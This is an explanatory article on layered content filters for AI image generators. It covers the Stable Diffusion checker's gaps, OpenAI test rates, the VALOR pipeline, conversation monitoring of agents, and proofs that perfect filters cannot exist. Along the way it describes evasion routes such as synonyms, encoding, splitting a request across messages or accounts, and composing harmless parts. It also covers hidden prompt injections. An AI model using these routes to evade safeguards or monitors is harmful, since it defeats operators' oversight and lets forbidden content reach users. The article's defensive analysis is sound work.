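The safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion turns the finished picture into a vector and compares it with 17 stored vectors. If its similarity to any of them exceeds the threshold set for that vector, the checker replaces the picture with a black image. El Khader and colleagues describe earlier research that worked out what the stored vectors stood for and found that all 17 concerned nudity, so violent pictures passed. A picture with a forbidden detail could also pass if a busy background made the whole picture less similar to the stored vectors.

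To prevent images of Marlow smoking, the operator would store pictures of the captain and of people smoking, and block any result that matched both. The wording of the prompt would no longer matter, whether the user had misspelled, translated, encoded, described or split the request. But the reference pictures are a kind of blocklist that somebody has to maintain. They can also match an unrelated sailor in a red coat, or a private person who looks like a celebrity.

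Automated detection misses some content even in broad categories. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested more than 20 automated ways to find children in captioned pictures. The most successful found 94%, and the best methods needed a lot of computing power.

Current services combine picture checks with models that turn bad requests into safe pictures. OpenAI tested one version of ChatGPT Images 2.5, called Sunburst, on prompts designed to produce forbidden images:

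| Subject of the prompts | Safe picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Politics | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| Other, including fabricated scenes with real people | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

The system stops sexual content mainly by blocking it, while political requests usually produce a harmless picture. Version 2.0 showed a forbidden picture for 1.64% of the same prompts, but the improvement to 1.09% was not statistically significant. The test included no ordinary prompts, so it does not measure the false positive rate. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for version 2.6, so these rates may not describe the current product.

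Version 2.5 also checks uploaded pictures together with the text. This lets it catch edit requests whose parts are each harmless alone, such as a picture of Marlow and the instruction "add a cigarette".

### VALOR, a pipeline of several checks

*Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* describes VALOR, which combines most of these defences. A prompt passes through the following steps:

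1. A word check looks for blocklisted words.
2. A semantic check compares the prompt's vector with those of known unsafe phrases.
3. A "value" check looks for acceptable ideas that become unacceptable together.
4. An intention check uses grammar to find words such as "forbidden" applied to an unsafe subject.
5. If any check flags the prompt, a language model rewrites it, with instructions that depend on which kind of problem the checks found. Prompts that no check flags continue unchanged.
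6. An image check examines the result. If it fails, VALOR adds a phrase such as "in artistic illustration style" and generates the picture again.

The value check is a pairing rule based on meaning. One of its examples is pole dancing in a parliament, where neither the act nor the place is objectionable alone. Let N be a set of phrases for one idea and T a set for the other, and let s(p, N) be the highest similarity between the prompt p and any phrase in N. The check flags the prompt if

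s(p, N) > τ and s(p, T) > τ

where τ is the threshold. With descriptions of Marlow in N and phrases about smoking in T, this becomes a co-occurrence rule that synonyms and spacing no longer defeat. It still can't separate smoking from refusing to smoke, because both prompts are close to both sets.

The intention check exists because image models handle negation badly. A language model interprets "naked running is forbidden" as a ban, but an image model may draw a naked runner. Similarly, a check that interpreted the anti-smoking poster prompt perfectly would allow it, and the image model might then draw Marlow with a lit cigarette in his mouth.

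VALOR's developers tested the checks on 412 prompts about such value conflicts, 259 of them unsafe. They then removed one part at a time. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Version | Unsafe prompts missed (of 259) | Harmless prompts flagged (of 153) | Pictures judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 29 | 10 | 96.8% |
| Without the word check | 35 | 11 | 96.8% |
| Without the semantic check | 43 | 7 | 97.1% |
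| Without the value check | 33 | 13 | 96.1% |
| Rewriting every prompt | 0 | 153 | 97.3% |
| No defence | 259 | 0 | 91.5% |

Rewriting everything produced slightly more safe pictures than the full pipeline, but it altered every harmless prompt. The main benefit of the detection steps is that they leave most of those prompts unchanged. The last row also shows that the test was easy. The older model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, produced safe pictures 91.5% of the time with no defence, so the pipeline lowered the share of unsafe pictures from 8.5% to 3.2%.

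The small differences between the checks are weak evidence. VALOR flags a prompt if any check does, so removing a check should never add false positives. Yet false positives rose from 10 to 13 without the value check, so something else must have varied between the runs. Another table in the paper lists no false positives for the same pair of models. Only the semantic check made a difference of more than a few prompts.

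On a collection of prompts likely to produce sexual images, VALOR raised the share of safe images from 67.9% to 92.7%. It also removed 98% to 100% of the unsafe content from prompts produced by four earlier attack methods. Those prompts came from existing collections, so nobody had adapted them to get past VALOR.

In the test of misleading negations, three of the four language models missed at most 8% of the prompts that needed rewriting, but the smallest, with 1.8 billion parameters, missed 31–33%. The language model added between 0.575 and 2.54 seconds per prompt. In the worst case, this raised the wait from 1.8 to 4.3 seconds, but the delay was hard to notice with an image model that already took 35 seconds.

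### Reviewing a conversation or an account

A check on a single message can't connect "Draw Captain Marlow on deck" with "Now put a cigarette in his hand". Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured how much it helps to check more of the conversation. They used 582 conversations in which a user splits a forbidden task into three to thirteen harmless-looking requests, and 583 harmless conversations for comparison. The tasks were for AI agents, which send emails and run programs, and a language model wrote the agents' side of the conversations.

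When set to flag at most 10% of harmless conversations, a monitor that checked only the agent's latest message caught 78% of the harmful ones, while a monitor that checked the whole conversation caught 96%. A 10% limit would be far too high for an image service, because nearly all its users are harmless, so most of its blocks would be mistakes.

The monitor also tended to flag conversations too early. Only 17% of the harmful conversations got their first flag between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task, compared with 50% for the best of the other designs. In Marlow's case, an early flag could block the picture of him on deck before anyone has mentioned a cigarette.

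Monitors also made mistakes when the agent refused. With most of the models tested, even monitors told to judge the agent's actions flagged 28–48% of conversations in which it had refused the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues point out that monitoring is a form of surveillance, and that such flags could send people to human review over requests the agent had refused.

Judging actions did help against another threat, hidden instructions for the agent in a document or website. A monitor did little better than chance at separating these cases from harmless ones when it judged the intent of the whole conversation, but separated them almost perfectly when it judged what the agent was doing. An image service can do the equivalent by checking the picture before showing it.

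A user can still put the two halves of a request in separate conversations, though account review can connect them later. For requests related to biological weapons, OpenAI uses reasoning models and human reviewers to look for patterns of misuse, and sometimes suspends the account. Account review can't take back a picture the user has already received, and someone with two accounts can divide the request between them.

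### What each layer adds to the Captain Marlow rule

The table shows what each defence would probably do on the invented service. Approximate matching still uses the original five-word rule, and the meaning check is applied to one message at a time.

| Prompt | Approximate matching | Meaning check | Picture check | Conversation review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cigarete" | blocks | blocks | blocks | blocks |
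| "having a smoke" | – | blocks | blocks | blocks |
| red-coated sailor with a one-eyed gull, smoking | – | blocks if it knows the captain | blocks if the likeness is clear | blocks if it knows the captain |
| eleven words between name and term | – | blocks | blocks if the cigarette is visible enough | blocks |
| German prompt | blocks, by luck | blocks if it understands German | blocks | blocks if it understands German |
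| encoded prompt | – | blocks if it can decode the text | blocks | blocks if it can decode the text |
| cigarette added in a second message | – | – | blocks | blocks |
| refusing a cigarette (harmless) | blocks wrongly | allows | allows if the picture shows a refusal | allows |

The picture check has the best results, but it runs only after the service has used computing power to generate the image, and it can miss a small cigarette.

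Adding better checks won't get the poster through if the old word rule can still block it, so the operator has to stop the rule from blocking prompts on its own. A match on "Marlow" and "cigarette" could instead send the prompt to a slower meaning check, which would make the decision. But if only matched prompts went to the slower check, a prompt that used a synonym would avoid both. The operator would do better to run the meaning check on all prompts and keep the word rule for cases where the exact words matter.

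### Why layers must fail on different prompts

If one check misses a share m₁ of forbidden prompts, another misses m₂, and their failures are unrelated, a share m₁ × m₂ gets past both. Two checks that each miss 20% would then together miss 4%. If they fail on the same prompts, they still miss 20%, and the second check adds nothing. When prompts use synonyms, a word list and an approximate matcher with the same entries fail on nearly the same ones.

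The test of ChatGPT Images 2.0 shows how often two real checks miss the same pictures. Among 685 forbidden pictures, the image check missed 87 and the prompt check missed 156. If the failures were unrelated, both checks would have missed about 20 of the same pictures (87 × 156 / 685), and if they overlapped completely, 87. Both actually missed 27. In thinking mode, according to OpenAI, the image check missed 107 of 464 forbidden pictures and the prompt check missed 242. Both missed 58, close to the 56 expected if the failures were unrelated. Checking text and checking pictures therefore seem different enough to make a good pair.

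This holds for a fixed set of test prompts, but an attacker looks for prompts that both checks miss and can reuse any they find.

Adding checks also increases false positives. If three checks each block 1% of harmless prompts and any of them can stop a request, together they block up to 3%. The service can block many acceptable requests for a small gain in safety, as happened when OpenAI added the chat model's refusals to the other checks on its 2025 image generator.

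### What no filter can guarantee

A word filter can apply its rule perfectly. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, note that a program can check any text against a list of banned phrases, or a regular-expression pattern, in a number of steps equal to the text's length. The Marlow rule is such a pattern, so the filter is never wrong about whether the two words are within five words of each other. Its errors come from the difference between that rule and what the operator wants.

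No program can perfectly enforce some rules about meaning. Suppose an operator wants to block every program that would ever delete a user's files. Take any program and add an instruction to delete the files as soon as it finishes. A perfect filter for the combined program would reveal whether the original ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that. Rice's theorem extends the argument to every non-trivial question about what programs do. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies the theorem to filters that classify code by its behaviour.

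Amer and colleagues show that if a model can produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists exactly when some algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the rule. If no such algorithm exists, every filter makes infinitely many errors, and a filter that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

Real services don't meet the assumption, because their outputs have a maximum length. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels with 24 bits of colour per pixel can take 2^25,165,824 forms. That number is finite, so a complete table of allowed and forbidden pictures exists in principle, though nobody could write it down. A filter that makes infinitely many errors may also make them rarely. Amer and colleagues show that, for any given pattern of use, some filter blocks everything forbidden and almost never blocks a permitted output, but they offer no general way to build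 it.

Glukhov and colleagues also show that, under two assumptions, a filter on outputs of limited length can be consistent only if it allows everything or blocks everything. They assume that the model can follow any instructions for disguising its output, and that the user may know how to undo a disguise the filter has never seen. Any harmless-looking text could then stand for a forbidden one. Both assumptions are strong, because models make mistakes with complicated instructions, and a filter that reads the user's input as well as the output may notice the instructions for the disguise. Glukhov and colleagues concede that their result doesn't cover such filters.

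Their third argument is that users can combine harmless pictures into a forbidden one without disguising any prompt. A user could ask for Captain Marlow with an empty hand, ask in another conversation for a cigarette on a white background, and join the two in an image editor. Each picture follows the rules, so even a filter that judges every picture correctly would allow both. Blocking all such parts would mean refusing ordinary pictures of sailors.

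The argument is weaker when the user lacks the knowledge to put the parts together. For example, any forbidden text can be assembled from permitted letters, but only by someone who already knows the text. A service therefore reveals the most when it supplies the difficult parts and leaves the user only easy ones. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), a later study of this problem, limits how much forbidden information a series of answers may reveal, and finds that guaranteeing such a limit makes the model less useful.

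Filters that use much less computing power than the model they guard face another limit. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there can be a model and a set of harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish from the harmless ones. The model can interpret the harmful prompts because it has more time to process them. The proof assumes that certain cryptographic puzzles take a minimum time to solve, however many computers work on them at once.

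The proof shows that such models can exist but doesn't establish how common they are. Ball and colleagues admit that the model in the proof may behave in a contrived way, but they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have become real ones, such as the flaw that thieves used in 2016 to steal more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

They prove similar limits for filters that rewrite prompts and for filters that check outputs. The limit on output checks holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model, but only where harm is hard to judge. Their example is a long business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. They note that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. A picture of a cartoon sailor smoking is much closer to the easy case, so the theorem gives little reason to give up on checking such pictures.

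### Raising the cost of misuse

None of these proofs shows that filters are useless. Glukhov and colleagues accept that trained detectors can make evasion harder. They want operators to treat filtering as a security problem and use tools such as access controls and user monitoring, rather than expect a better classifier to solve it. Amer and colleagues recommend stating how many errors are acceptable in a service, for what kind of use and against what kind of attacker.

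They also give a simple lower limit for the expected damage per use:

α × σ × λ

Here α is the share of requests that come from someone seeking forbidden output, σ is the chance that such a person gets it past the filter, and λ is the smallest loss from a success. If one request in 1,000 comes from such a person, one in five of those succeeds, and each success causes a loss of at least $100, the expected loss is at least 2 cents per request. A filter that halves the success rate halves that figure.

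Creţu and colleagues measure a defence by how many prompts a user needs to get past it. They tested a proposed safeguard against child abuse images by training image models on public datasets with pictures of children filtered out. For legal and ethical reasons, they tried to generate a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses. Filtering made such a picture harder to obtain, but at most 12 prompts were still enough to get one with high probability. Filtering also made the models worse at generating related things, such as playgrounds.

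If each try takes ten seconds, 12 tries take two minutes. Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer might aim to keep a user from getting past the filter for something like 20 years, which is enough time for about 63 million tries. To keep the user's chance of success over that period below 95%, fewer than one try in 21 million could work. The success rates measured for image services are all far higher than that.

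Operators can also restrict repeated tries. With a limit of 20 pictures a day, the 300 or so tries needed at a success rate of 1% take about 15 days, and a service that suspends accounts after repeated violations may stop the user sooner. When a group shares its successes, retraining the picture check that failed helps the operator more than blocking the prompt's words, because the group still wants the same picture.
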